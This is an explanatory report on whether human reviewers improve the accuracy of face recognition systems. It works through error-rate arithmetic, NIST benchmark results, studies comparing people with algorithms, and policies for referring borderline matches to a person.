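# Whether human review still adds accuracy once face recognition algorithms outperform people

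## What does a human reviewer of a face match do, and how are errors counted?

Face recognition software compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Police forces use it to look for wanted people, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and licensing offices to find applicants who already hold a licence under another name. In nearly all of these uses, a person checks at least some of the results. The leading algorithms now match strangers' faces more accurately than most people can, so it is no longer clear what the human check adds.

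Suppose a police van with a camera on its roof is parked on a shopping street. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find, and flags one man as a match. An officer looks at the camera still and the watchlist photograph and thinks they show two different men. Under the procedure in the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained officer always compares the images and decides whether to approach, so the officer's view prevails. Rejecting the match spares a stranger a stop if the system was wrong, but lets a wanted man go if it was right.

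### Scores and thresholds

In *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, Noyes and Hill describe how the system reaches its result. The algorithm finds the face in the image and passes it through a neural network with many layers. Early layers pick out lines and dots, deeper layers combine these into more complex features, and the network produces a list of numbers that describes the face, called a template. The network learns the features from large collections of photographs, sometimes millions, labelled with the identity of each face. The algorithm then calculates a similarity score from the angle or distance between two templates. A higher score means that the faces are more alike.

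An officer who doubts a score can only re-examine the photographs, because the reasons for the score can't be looked up. Templates use private formats that only their developers can interpret, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of 203 algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency.

Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. A false match occurs when the system declares that images of two different people show the same person, and a missed match occurs when it declares that two images of the same person show different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that result in a false match, and the missed match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that result in a missed match.

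Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the share of true matches missed. In an example from Noyes and Hill, a weak system misses 13% of true matches at a false match rate of 10%, 30% at 1%, and 53% at 0.1%. With good algorithms, lowering the false match rate adds far fewer misses. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*, a trade press report from March 2026, says that an algorithm ranked only 112th in its category missed about 1.1% of true matches between border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million.

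The more comparisons a system makes, the stricter its threshold must be. Verification compares one image with one other, as at a passport gate. Identification compares one image with a database of many people, and each entry adds another chance of a false match. Guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, allow passport gates a false match rate of up to 0.1%, which means accepting up to one impostor in a thousand. At that rate, a watchlist of 10,000 faces would produce about ten false matches for every person who walked past.

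Police systems therefore run at much higher thresholds. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software that two British forces used. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, it set off a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on the list. With 1,000 faces, the figure was one in 60,000. Both rates work out to roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons. This figure is rough because only seven test subjects set off false alerts at that threshold, in a search against some 178,000 photographs, and Mansfield scaled the result down to watchlists of ordinary size.

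### Where the person stands

The officer by the van can reject a match the system reports but cannot add one. The officer never sees the thousands of faces that scored below the threshold.

Elsewhere the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer before making the final decision, as when detectives search a custody database with a picture from a security camera. The threshold in such searches is zero, and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. NIST points out that a search for somebody who is not in the database still returns a full list of candidates, and the reviewer has to notice that all of them are wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested a one-to-one version in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. Volunteers rated pairs of faces already labeled "same person" or "different people", and some of them believed that a computer had supplied the label. Aided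 accuracy is the accuracy of final decisions made after a person has seen the algorithm's answer, and it may differ from the accuracy of the same person working alone.

In fusion, the reviewer rates the pair without knowing the similarity score, and a formula then combines the rating with the score, for instance by putting both on one scale and averaging them. White, Towler and colleagues told the British Parliament in 2021, in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, that pooling the judgments of several people and algorithms gives the best accuracy. But Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that in operational use the reviewer normally sees the algorithm's result first and then checks it.

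The system can also refer cases to a person, as when an automatic passport gate opens for travellers who match their photograph and sends the others to an officer. The officer can admit genuine travellers whom the gate turned away, but does not see impostors whom the gate let through. The Frontex guidelines allow a gate to turn away up to 5% of genuine travellers, so where impostors are rare, nearly everyone who reaches the officer is who they claim to be.

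### What a veto does to the counts

Suppose that a system compares 1,000 pairs of images of the same person and 1,000 pairs of different people, and gets 2% of each wrong. A reviewer then checks every declared match, rejecting 15 of the 20 false ones and, by mistake, one in ten of the true ones. (The numbers are invented, but an error rate of one in ten is not harsh: Howard and colleagues put human error on unfamiliar faces above 10%.)

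| | Algorithm alone | After the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, match declared | 980 | 882 |
| Same person, match missed | 20 | 118 |
| Different people, false match | 20 | 5 |
| Different people, no match declared | 980 | 995 |
| Total errors | 40 | 123 |

The reviewer sees only the pairs that the algorithm called a match, so the 20 matches it missed stay missed. The reviewer can only change a "match" to "no match", which removes a false match if the pair showed different people and adds a missed match if it showed the same person. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore leave those 20 errors.

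Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, gives the general rule for any two tests that a person must both pass. Write F for a false match rate and M for a missed match rate, with the subscripts a for the algorithm and r for the reviewer:

F(combined) = F_a × F_r

M(combined) = M_a + M_r − M_a × M_r

With the numbers above, false matches fall to 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5%, and missed matches rise to 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.002 = 11.8%. In Daugman's example, a strong test errs once in 1,000 trials in each direction, so it makes 200 errors in 200,000 trials. Adding a weaker test that errs once in 100 reduces false matches to 1 but raises missed matches to 1,099. The total is 1,100 errors, 5.5 times as many as the strong test makes alone.

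The formulas assume that the two tests fail independently, which is doubtful when the algorithm and the reviewer compare the same two photographs. A pair that the algorithm wrongly matches may well show two people who really do look alike, and the reviewer will then pass more false matches than an ordinary face test would suggest. True matches that clear a high threshold may likewise be easier than average, and the reviewer would then reject fewer of them. So F_r and M_r have to be measured on pairs that the algorithm has already declared a match.

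The total also doesn't settle whether the veto is worthwhile, since a wrongful stop and a missed suspect are not equally harmful. But it does show that a reviewer shouldn't be judged only by the false matches they catch, because, as Daugman remarks, any system can bring its false accepts to zero by rejecting everybody.

### Accuracy across all thresholds

The table describes one system at one threshold. To compare a cautious person with a lenient algorithm, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the threshold either one uses. They mostly use AUC, the area under the curve. They start with a very strict threshold and relax it step by step. At each step they plot the share of same-person pairs accepted against the share of different-person pairs accepted, then measure the area under the resulting curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.0.

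AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. If three same-person pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and three different-person pairs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the same-person pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89.

People can have an AUC too if they rate their certainty instead of just answering yes or no. Howard and colleagues used a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the faces show different people to "absolutely certain" that they show the same person. The six gaps between the points serve as thresholds.

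AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no agency would choose. A system set to allow one false match in a million operates at the extreme edge of the curve, where two judges with the same AUC can differ a good deal.

### Rare and common targets

How far an officer can trust an alert depends on both the system's error rates and the base rate, the share of the people scanned who are on the watchlist. In Mansfield's tests, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list who walked past, and set off a false alert for one in 6,000 of the others.

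If 60,000 people walk past the van and 200 of them are on the watchlist, the system sends about 178 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so roughly one alert in 19 is wrong. If only two of them are on the list, the same software, watchlist and threshold produce about two correct alerts and the same 10 false ones, so about 85% of alerts are wrong.

The base rate also changes the effect of the reviewer's veto. The reviewer from the table rejects three-quarters of false matches and a tenth of true ones. In the crowd with 200 wanted people, this reviewer would remove seven or eight false alerts and lose about 18 correct ones. In the crowd with two, the reviewer would still remove seven or eight false alerts but would probably lose no correct ones.

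Public arguments about police trials have often confused the two ways of counting errors. White and colleagues cite two studies of the London police's early live trials. The police divided the number of false alerts by the number of people who passed the camera and reported an error rate of 0.1%. The University of Essex divided it by the number of faces the system flagged and reported 80%. The police figure measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer judging an alert needs the Essex figure, which measures how often alerts are wrong.

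The reviewer also often decides what counts as an error in the records. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets definitions for forces in England and Wales, an alert is false if the operator decides that the two images show different people, even if nobody has spoken to the person. It becomes a "confirmed" false alert only after officers have engaged with the person. London's police reported ten wrongly flagged people in the year to September 2025, and officers did not stop four of them, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If nobody established who those four were by other means, they were counted as errors only because an officer judged that the images did not match. A wanted man whom an officer wrongly dismissed as a mismatch would also be counted as a software error.

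### Three questions about the reviewer

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the reviewer is accurate, whether the reviewer is more accurate than the algorithm, and whether the two together are more accurate than the algorithm alone. The answers can differ. Someone who judges nine pairs in ten correctly is doing well for a person but badly compared with a good algorithm. That person might still improve the result if the algorithm's few errors fall on photographs that people find easy. Even a reviewer who is more accurate than the algorithm adds nothing by approving every match it proposes.

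Most published tests measure only the algorithm. NIST's 2019 evaluation excluded live systems with a person in the loop. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) leaves out any correction of bias by the operator. The College of Policing defines accuracy as covering both the technology and the human decision, but the two rates it prescribes count alerts, so an officer who correctly rejects a false alert does not improve either rate. Edakoth and colleagues find that international standards for biometric testing also do not consider the combined performance of people and algorithms.

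The subject here is the third question, whether a person and an algorithm together make fewer errors than the algorithm alone. Answering it requires counting one system's errors on the same set of cases with and without the reviewer.

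## On which photographs do algorithms now beat people?

The best algorithms now make far fewer errors than ordinary people on clear photographs of cooperative adults. Forensic specialists come closer to the algorithms' accuracy, and people may still be more accurate on a few kinds of photograph. These differences partly determine how much a reviewer can add.

### Twenty hard pairs

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Participants rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person, so the team could calculate each participant's AUC and compare it with the algorithms' scores.

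UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) explains that three of the groups had some claim to expertise with faces. Forensic examiners write reports on facial comparisons for courts. "Reviewers" were also specialists but made quicker decisions, for instance on visa applications, and they had more expertise than many of the people who routinely check matches. Super-recognizers have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, and London's Metropolitan Police has employed similar people. The other two groups were students and fingerprint examiners, who compare fine visual detail professionally, but not in faces.

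Examiners, reviewers and super-recognizers all beat the fingerprint examiners and the students, and did not differ statistically significantly from one another. Scores varied widely within every group. The algorithms were neural networks developed between 2015 and 2017. They improved with each generation, and the best scored above the median examiner.

The team then tried fusion, averaging one examiner's ratings with the scores of the best algorithm. This combination was the most accurate, ahead of two examiners averaged together. Nobody checks the algorithm's answer in fusion, so the result doesn't prove that a human check improves face recognition, although people often cite it as proof. The examiners were also among the best human judges available, and the result doesn't show whether a weaker judge would help as much.

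The test used only twenty pairs, and it may have favoured the algorithms. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, call the pairs "human-difficult". A test that concentrates on photographs people find hard puts them at a disadvantage against algorithms that make their errors on different photographs.

### What the best algorithms miss today

The algorithms of 2017 are long out of date. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the scientists behind NIST's tests, illustrates the progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score so low that 48% of pairs of different people would have reached it. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach.

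In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, developers submit software and NIST runs it on photographs from government files. The top of the ranking changes slowly. Biometric Update noted only one significant newcomer among the leaders between the January and March 2026 editions. The most recent figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, which restates NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition software and has an algorithm in the ranking, but the best result in each row below belongs to a competitor. The median is the middle result among the developers that NIST lists.

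| Photographs compared | False match rate | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head angle differing by 45° or more | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
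| Two border webcam photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

A dozen years of ageing or a turned head now makes little difference to the best algorithms. Kiosk photographs are still a problem because nobody supervises the camera, so many travellers are looking down and some faces are partly out of the frame. The best algorithm misses about one true match in 30, even when allowed a false match rate ten times higher than for the border photographs.

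On border photographs, the median algorithm misses about 17 times as many true matches as the best, as the two right-hand columns show. An agency with a middling product, or a good one it hasn't updated for years, does not get the accuracy reported for the best algorithms.

Images from investigations can be far worse than any in the table. In March 2020, Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on photographs from child exploitation cases. The best one missed 24.7% of true matches at a false match rate of 1%, a very lenient setting. Newer algorithms probably do better, because the lowest miss rate on visa and border photographs has since fallen from 0.42% to 0.14%. But the result shows that accuracy on visa photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on pictures that weren't taken for identification.

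### The price of a tenfold stricter threshold

An agency that wants fewer false matches can tighten the threshold instead of adding a reviewer. To compare the two options, it needs to know how many more true matches the stricter threshold would miss.

The 2020 report gives results for the same visa photographs at two false match rates, which allows an estimate of how much a stricter rate increases missed matches. One leading algorithm missed 0.04% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 0.27% at one in a million. Another missed 0.12% and 0.46%. Among the leading algorithms generally, lowering the false match rate a hundredfold multiplied missed matches by about four to seven. If each tenfold reduction multiplied them by the same factor, that factor was roughly 2 to 2.6.

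If that factor applied to the best current result on visa and border photographs, missed matches would rise from 0.14% at one in a million to between 0.3% and 0.4% at one in ten million. This assumes that the 2020 ratio still holds and extends to stricter thresholds. The estimate covers only good photographs, and the increase can be much steeper on harder faces.

### Comparing people with these figures

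On standard tests, the average person misjudges 20% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces, and passport officers have done about as badly. People make these errors even when the photographs are good. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a common measure of this ability, the two pictures of the same person were taken with different cameras but only minutes apart.

The 20% and 0.14% figures come from very different tests, so they don't show that the algorithm is more than a hundred times better. Designers of human tests look for different people who resemble each other, because otherwise nearly everyone would get a perfect score. NIST mostly pairs people with strangers, matching them at most by sex. When Grother and colleagues restricted the comparisons to strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the leading algorithm missed 0.16% of true matches, up from 0.04%, at the same false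 match rate.

A person could not complete NIST's test. Estimating a false match rate of one in a million from just ten false matches requires comparing ten million pairs of photographs. At ten seconds a pair, that would take a person more than three years without a break.

The best evidence comes from the few tests in which people and algorithms judged the same pairs of photographs. Good algorithms consistently did much better than ordinary people, but the difference between algorithms and specialists was smaller.

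### Examiners, super-recognizers and networks on one test

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs a yearly proficiency test for professionals who compare faces. The 2018 test had 20 pairs of images typical of high-quality casework, 13 showing the same person and seven showing different people. Sixteen forensic examiners took it individually, and 19 laboratories submitted group answers. Researchers then gave the same pairs to 37 super-recognizers, ten open-source neural networks and 106 novices. Most of the novices were London police officers who had never compared faces professionally.

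The laboratories came first, with an average AUC of 0.974. Examiners scored 0.910, super-recognizers 0.880 and the networks 0.876, with no significant difference among the three. Novices scored 0.762. Examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognizers. In a separate test, examiners did better than students when they had 30 seconds to view each pair, but not when they had two seconds. An examiner's score is therefore a poor guide to how well an officer can identify a suspect who is walking past.

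Examiners and super-recognizers also made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were confident declarations that two different people were the same person, and the examiners made no such error. Examiners called 9.1% of comparisons inconclusive, while super-recognizers almost never did. The two groups' similar AUCs do not reflect this difference, because AUC does not depend on how much evidence a judge requires before declaring a match. If either group could veto an algorithm's matches, examiners would probably let through fewer false ones, and super-recognizers would probably reject fewer true ones.

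The networks differed from both. People and networks tended to agree about which same-person pairs looked most alike, but when the photos showed different people, the pairs that people found more alike tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks (an average correlation of −0.19). If that held generally, human review would help, because an algorithm's false matches would often look obviously wrong to a person.

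It would be unwise to count on this, because the correlation rests on seven pairs and another seven might give a different answer. The pairs were also meant to be challenging. If the test's designer picked strangers who look alike to people, the test would have left out the obviously different faces on which people and networks usually agree.

Averaging the judgments of human experts and networks again did well, reaching AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 and almost always beating averages of people alone or networks alone. But the networks in this test were freely available models, and the leading commercial algorithms might have scored higher, so the near-tie between examiners and networks doesn't show that examiners match the best software of 2026.

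### Where the lead narrows

Grother considers algorithms far superior on strangers' faces, especially when the person checking is tired, untrained or short of time. Algorithms are also ahead in large searches, because a person can know only about 5,000 faces, while a computer can search millions. He sees three areas where people may be ahead: recognising somebody they know well, ruling out a match because of a small feature that only one photograph shows, and telling twins or siblings apart in good images. These are an expert's judgments, not results from a head-to-head test, but they identify cases where a reviewer can add information that the similarity score may lack.

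Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population. In a search of 12 million mugshots, some pairs recorded as different people scored as high as true matches. Grother attributes this partly to twins and siblings, and partly to clerical errors that put the same person in the files under two identities. A very low false match rate among strangers does not protect someone from being mistaken for a twin on the watchlist. NIST (2022) therefore tested twins separately, using photographs from the Twins Days festival and immigration files.

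**Low resolution.** Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score when compared with a larger photograph of somebody else, so low resolution can cause false matches as well as missed ones. The false match rate also rises as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that allows one false match in a million passport-style photographs may therefore allow many more when the picture comes from a distant security camera, and poor images have contributed to wrongful arrests. These errors do not put people ahead, because much of the detail a reviewer would need is missing too.

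**Race and country of birth.** The same threshold can produce very different false match rates in different groups. Grother reports one recent algorithm's false match rates for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold with a nominal rate of about one in 33,000. The rate was one in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and one in 1,550, about 15 times as high, when both were born in Ghana. Pairs with one man from each country almost never matched.

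False matches therefore mainly affect people who share an origin with somebody in the database. Human review may not correct this, since Grother also lists faces from an unfamiliar demographic group among the conditions in which people do worst compared with algorithms. An algorithm can be more accurate than the reviewer for every group and still produce many more false matches for some groups than for others.

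Ageing hardly affects the best algorithms' results on adult mugshots, but teenagers' faces change quickly. Grother reports that one commercial algorithm from 2024, searching a database of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who were photographed in their early teens and searched for with a new photograph ten years later. Other algorithms did much better.

### Faces the algorithm has seen before

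An algorithm may score well on a benchmark because it learned from photographs of the people in the test. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters at strict thresholds.

The training collection WebFace42M contains photographs of about two million people, mostly gathered by searching the web for celebrities' names. Researchers used a separate algorithm to search it for the people in IJB-C, a benchmark often used in academic research. The search flagged 14.3% of them, even though the creators of WebFace42M had reported removing the overlap. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged cases by eye and could reach a judgment on 58. From these they estimated that about one in ten people in IJB-C also appears in the training data.

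To measure the effect on accuracy, they used another celebrity collection, MS1MV3, in which the search flagged 88.6% of the people. They tested a single algorithm, trained on WebFace42M, first on everyone and then only on people the search had not flagged.

| False match rate | Missed matches, everyone | Missed matches, shared people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
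| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The effect is larger at stricter thresholds. Training pushes apart the templates of different people in the training data, so even the look-alikes among them get low scores. A fairly low threshold then keeps false matches down to one in a million, and few true matches fall below it. Some look-alikes among people the algorithm has never seen score much higher, so the threshold has to rise (here from 0.34 to 0.53), and more true matches fall below it. The higher threshold accounts for about half of the increase in missed matches at one in a million. The rest occurs because two photographs of the same unseen person also match less well.

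In these figures, after the shared people were removed, the first tenfold tightening multiplied missed matches by 2.7 and the second by 4.3, so missed matches cannot safely be assumed to double with every tenfold tightening.

The 13.9-fold increase may overstate the effect of contamination. Dai and colleagues showed that removing the same number of people at random made no difference, so the smaller sample was not the cause. But the people left after the cleaning may be harder to recognise for other reasons, for instance because they are less famous and have fewer and worse photographs online. A second algorithm, trained on a much smaller part of the same corpus, had presumably learned fewer of the removed faces, yet its miss rate also rose, from 4.4% to 29.1%. The figure also does not apply to IJB-C, where the overlap is far smaller. IJB-C is limited in a different way, because it supports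 only about 2.7 million independent comparisons at a false match rate of one in a million, enough to expect about three false matches.

NIST's figures are much better protected against overlap with training data. NIST keeps its test images from developers, and the images come from visa, immigration, border and arrest files instead of celebrity websites. One earlier NIST study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Developers can't train on the withheld images, but their training data may still include other photographs of the same people. Some American mugshots circulate online, and a company that supplies border agencies may hold other photographs of the same travellers. Any such overlap is probably small compared with the 89% in MS1MV3, so the NIST figures deserve more trust than scores on public benchmarks. The 20 pairs that Phillips and colleagues used are less protected because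 anyone can download them.

High scores on the two most widely used sets of masked faces are poor evidence that an algorithm can recognise a masked person who was not in its training data. Dai and colleagues flagged 60% and 49% of the people in those sets as also present in WebFace42M, a large training set for face recognition.

Even a clean benchmark leaves out deliberate deception unless it is designed to test for it. One example of such deception is a morph, a photograph blended from two faces so that it resembles both people. Where applicants supply their own passport photographs, two people could use a morph to try to share one passport. Grother reports that software that looks for signs of morphing in a single image does not generalise to new morphing methods, and that comparing the image with a live photograph works better.

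### Who is ahead

The table compares the best current algorithms with people. Where no study has tested both on the same photographs, the verdict is a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Condition | Who is ahead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs of adult strangers, ordinary person checking | Algorithms, by a wide margin | Students and novices scored well below good algorithms on shared tests |
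| The same, forensic examiner with hours to spend | Probably algorithms, narrowly | Examiners tied with open-source networks; leading software may be better |
| The same, forensic laboratory working as a group | Uncertain | Laboratories beat open-source networks in 2018 |
| Searches of large databases | Algorithms | People can't compare millions of faces |
| Turned heads, or adults photographed many years apart | Probably algorithms | Best algorithms miss about 0.2% |
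| Unattended kiosk photographs | Probably the best algorithms; less clear for average ones | Best misses 3.3%, median 13.2% |
| Very low resolution | Neither is dependable | Strangers can receive high scores, and reviewers lack detail |
| Identical twins and siblings | Possibly people, if the images are sharp | Expert judgment |
| Somebody the viewer knows well | Possibly people | Expert judgment |
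| Faces from a group unfamiliar to the viewer | Algorithms, but with unequal error rates | False match rates differed about 15-fold by country of birth |
| Teenagers photographed ten years apart | Uncertain | One algorithm missed 15% to 22% |
| Masked faces | Not settled by the common benchmarks | About half or more of the people also appear in training data |

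## When can a less accurate judge improve a more accurate one?

Suppose an algorithm and a human independently judge whether two photographs show the same person, and each answers only "same" or "different". When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Anyone choosing between their answers needs to know how often the algorithm is right in such cases.

Call the algorithm's probability of being right a, and the person's h. If their errors are independent, the algorithm is right and the person wrong on a(1 − h) of all pairs, and the person is right and the algorithm wrong on h(1 − a). The algorithm is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

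a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an algorithm is right 99% of the time and a person 85%, 10,000 pairs divide as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 8,415 | 1,485 |
| Algorithm wrong | 85 | 15 |

The algorithm and the person disagree on 1,570 pairs, and the algorithm is right on 1,485 of them (94.6%). If the person's decision always prevails, review corrects 85 errors but adds 1,485, so the total rises from 100 to 1,500. The agency would get the same decisions without the algorithm. A human veto does less damage because the person can overturn only declared matches, but the same arithmetic applies to those matches.

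*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the 85 pairs the opportunity and the 1,485 pairs the risk. An agency that sends only some pairs to a person takes on only the opportunity and risk in those pairs. Human review therefore improves accuracy only if the agency can choose a group of pairs in which the opportunity is larger than the risk before anyone knows the right answers.

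### Odds that change from case to case

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people who share a goal but differ in ability should make a joint decision. According to *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations*, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each weight is proportional to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. These odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, which gives 99 to 1 for the algorithm and about 5.7 to 1 for the person. The rule uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying them. With natural logarithms, the algorithm's weight is 4.6 and the person's is 1.7.

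With only two voters, the one with the heavier weight always decides the outcome. A person whose odds were 5.7 to 1 on every pair could never change a decision, so the agency could skip the review without losing accuracy. Three such people would have a combined weight of 5.2, enough to outvote the algorithm whenever all three disagreed with it. On 10,000 pairs, they would correct about 61 of the algorithm's errors and introduce about 33 new ones, cutting the total from 100 to about 72. This modest improvement would require 30,000 human judgments, and it depends on three people making independent errors about the same photographs.

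A single reviewer can be useful because the algorithm's odds of being right vary from pair to pair. The 99% is an average over pairs with very high or very low similarity scores, where the algorithm is hardly ever wrong, and pairs with scores near the threshold, where it often is. Suppose it is right on only two in three of the pairs near the threshold, which gives it odds of 2 to 1. If a person's odds on those pairs are still 5.7 to 1, then by the formula above the person would be right in 74% of disagreements and should prevail.

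The odds also depend on how common true matches are. In the earlier example, 60,000 people walked past a police camera, 200 of them on the watchlist. The system sent about 178 correct alerts and 10 false ones. If an officer judges 85% of each kind correctly, about three in four of the officer's rejections would be mistakes. With only two wanted people in the crowd, the system sent about two correct alerts and the same 10 false ones, so the same officer's rejections would almost always be right.

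People's chances of being right also vary from pair to pair, and asking how sure they are partly shows when they are likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and several neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". On the most distorted images, a formula that combined only the answers of one person and one network was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's confidence as well raised it to 72.2%.

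However, Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that following the more confident of two people makes decisions worse on questions that most people get wrong. People are more confident in answers that more people would give, and those answers are usually but not always right. Reviewers could well make the same confident mistake about two strangers who look alike to nearly everyone.

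### Errors that people and algorithms share

The table above assumes that the person does as well on the 100 pairs the algorithm gets wrong as on any others. If blur or a close resemblance misleads both, the person will do worse on those 100. Suppose the person gets 50 of them wrong instead of 15, with the same 1,500 errors overall. The person can then correct only 50 of the algorithm's errors, and the algorithm is right in 96.7% of disagreements. If the person got none of the 100 wrong, the algorithm would still be right in 93.8%. When one judge is right 99% of the time and the other 85%, letting the weaker one win every disagreement isn't sensible, however their errors overlap. Overlap matters more on borderline pairs, where the two are closer in accuracy.

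The evidence on overlap for faces is mixed. In the European proficiency test described earlier, people's ratings and networks' scores had a slightly negative correlation on seven pairs of different people. Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2022), in *Twin identification over viewpoint change*, used 40 pairs showing the same person, 40 showing unrelated people and 40 showing identical twins, with each kind shown at three combinations of viewing angles. In six of the nine resulting conditions, people's average ratings correlated significantly and positively with the network's scores (0.38 to 0.63). All the pairs within a condition had the same right answer, so pairs that misled people also tended to shift the network's score in the wrong direction. This result deserves more weight than the first because it comes from 40 pairs per condition rather than seven in total.

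In the same experiment, the network perfectly separated pairs of the same person from pairs of unrelated people (an AUC of 1.0), so a reviewer could not have improved its ranking. On identical twins, the network reached 0.96, while the student participants averaged 0.87 on frontal photographs and less when one head was turned. This counts against the suggestion that people have an advantage with twins, at least for untrained people who can see little of the hair.

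An agency could also add a second algorithm instead of a person. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks, so adding a person to a network contributed more new information than adding another network. But the experiments used images of animals and objects, and the networks were about as accurate as the people. In face recognition, a second algorithm would usually be much more accurate than a reviewer, and that advantage may outweigh its greater overlap with the first algorithm.

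Overlap also undermines the log-odds rule, because adding the weights of two judges who rely on the same evidence counts that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes this mistake when combining an AI's recommendation with their own opinion. In the model, if the two draw on largely the same information, it is always better to let one of them decide alone, the person if the AI is weak and the AI if it is strong.

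### Sending only doubtful pairs to a person

An agency can accept the algorithm's answer where it is nearly always right and ask a person only about the rest. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 pairs have borderline scores, and the algorithm gets 50 of those wrong, along with 50 of the remaining 9,850.

| Who decides | Errors in 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Algorithm decides every pair | 100 |
| Person decides every pair, 85% right | 1,500 |
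| Person decides the 150 borderline pairs, 85% right on them | about 73 |
| Person decides the 150 borderline pairs, 60% right on them | 110 |
| A perfect reviewer decides the 150 borderline pairs | 50 |

The person looks at 1.5% of the pairs and removes about a quarter of the errors. But this reduces errors only if the person is right on more than two-thirds of the borderline pairs, which is the algorithm's accuracy on them. If the photographs that are hard for the algorithm are also hard for people, the person's accuracy on these pairs will be lower than on an ordinary face test, and referring them may add errors. Even a perfect reviewer can't correct the 50 errors the algorithm makes on pairs with clear scores, because those pairs aren't referred.

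The system should refer cases to a human at scores where it is often wrong, and these scores need not be evenly spread around the threshold. At a passport gate, for example, nearly everyone the gate turns away is the passport's true holder, so an officer can correct many errors just below the threshold.

*Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) tested a version of this policy with three neural networks and four public test sets of 6,000 pairs each. The sets focused on age differences, turned heads, masks and poor image quality. Sixty volunteers judged the pairs with the lowest network certainty, plus a sample of the others, without seeing the networks' answers. A volunteer's answer replaced the network's only if the network's certainty was below 37% and the volunteer's certainty was higher by a set margin.

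The gains ranged from nothing to 2.35 percentage points. The network that gained most had judged only 73.5% of the masked pairs correctly. People decided 1,871 of those pairs, removing a net 141 errors. A better network, right on 85.6% of the same pairs, gained about four correct answers from 778 human decisions. The volunteers beat the networks only where the networks' certainty was below 10%, and like the networks, they were least accurate on the pairs where the networks were least certain. Knoche and Rigoll chose their cut-offs empirically and do not report testing them on separate pairs, so even these gains may be overstated.

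### Averaging and the proximal accuracy rule

Referral gives the decision on a pair entirely to the person. Averaging combines both judgments, and some of their errors cancel out, so a person can help even if they are no more accurate than the algorithm on any group of pairs.

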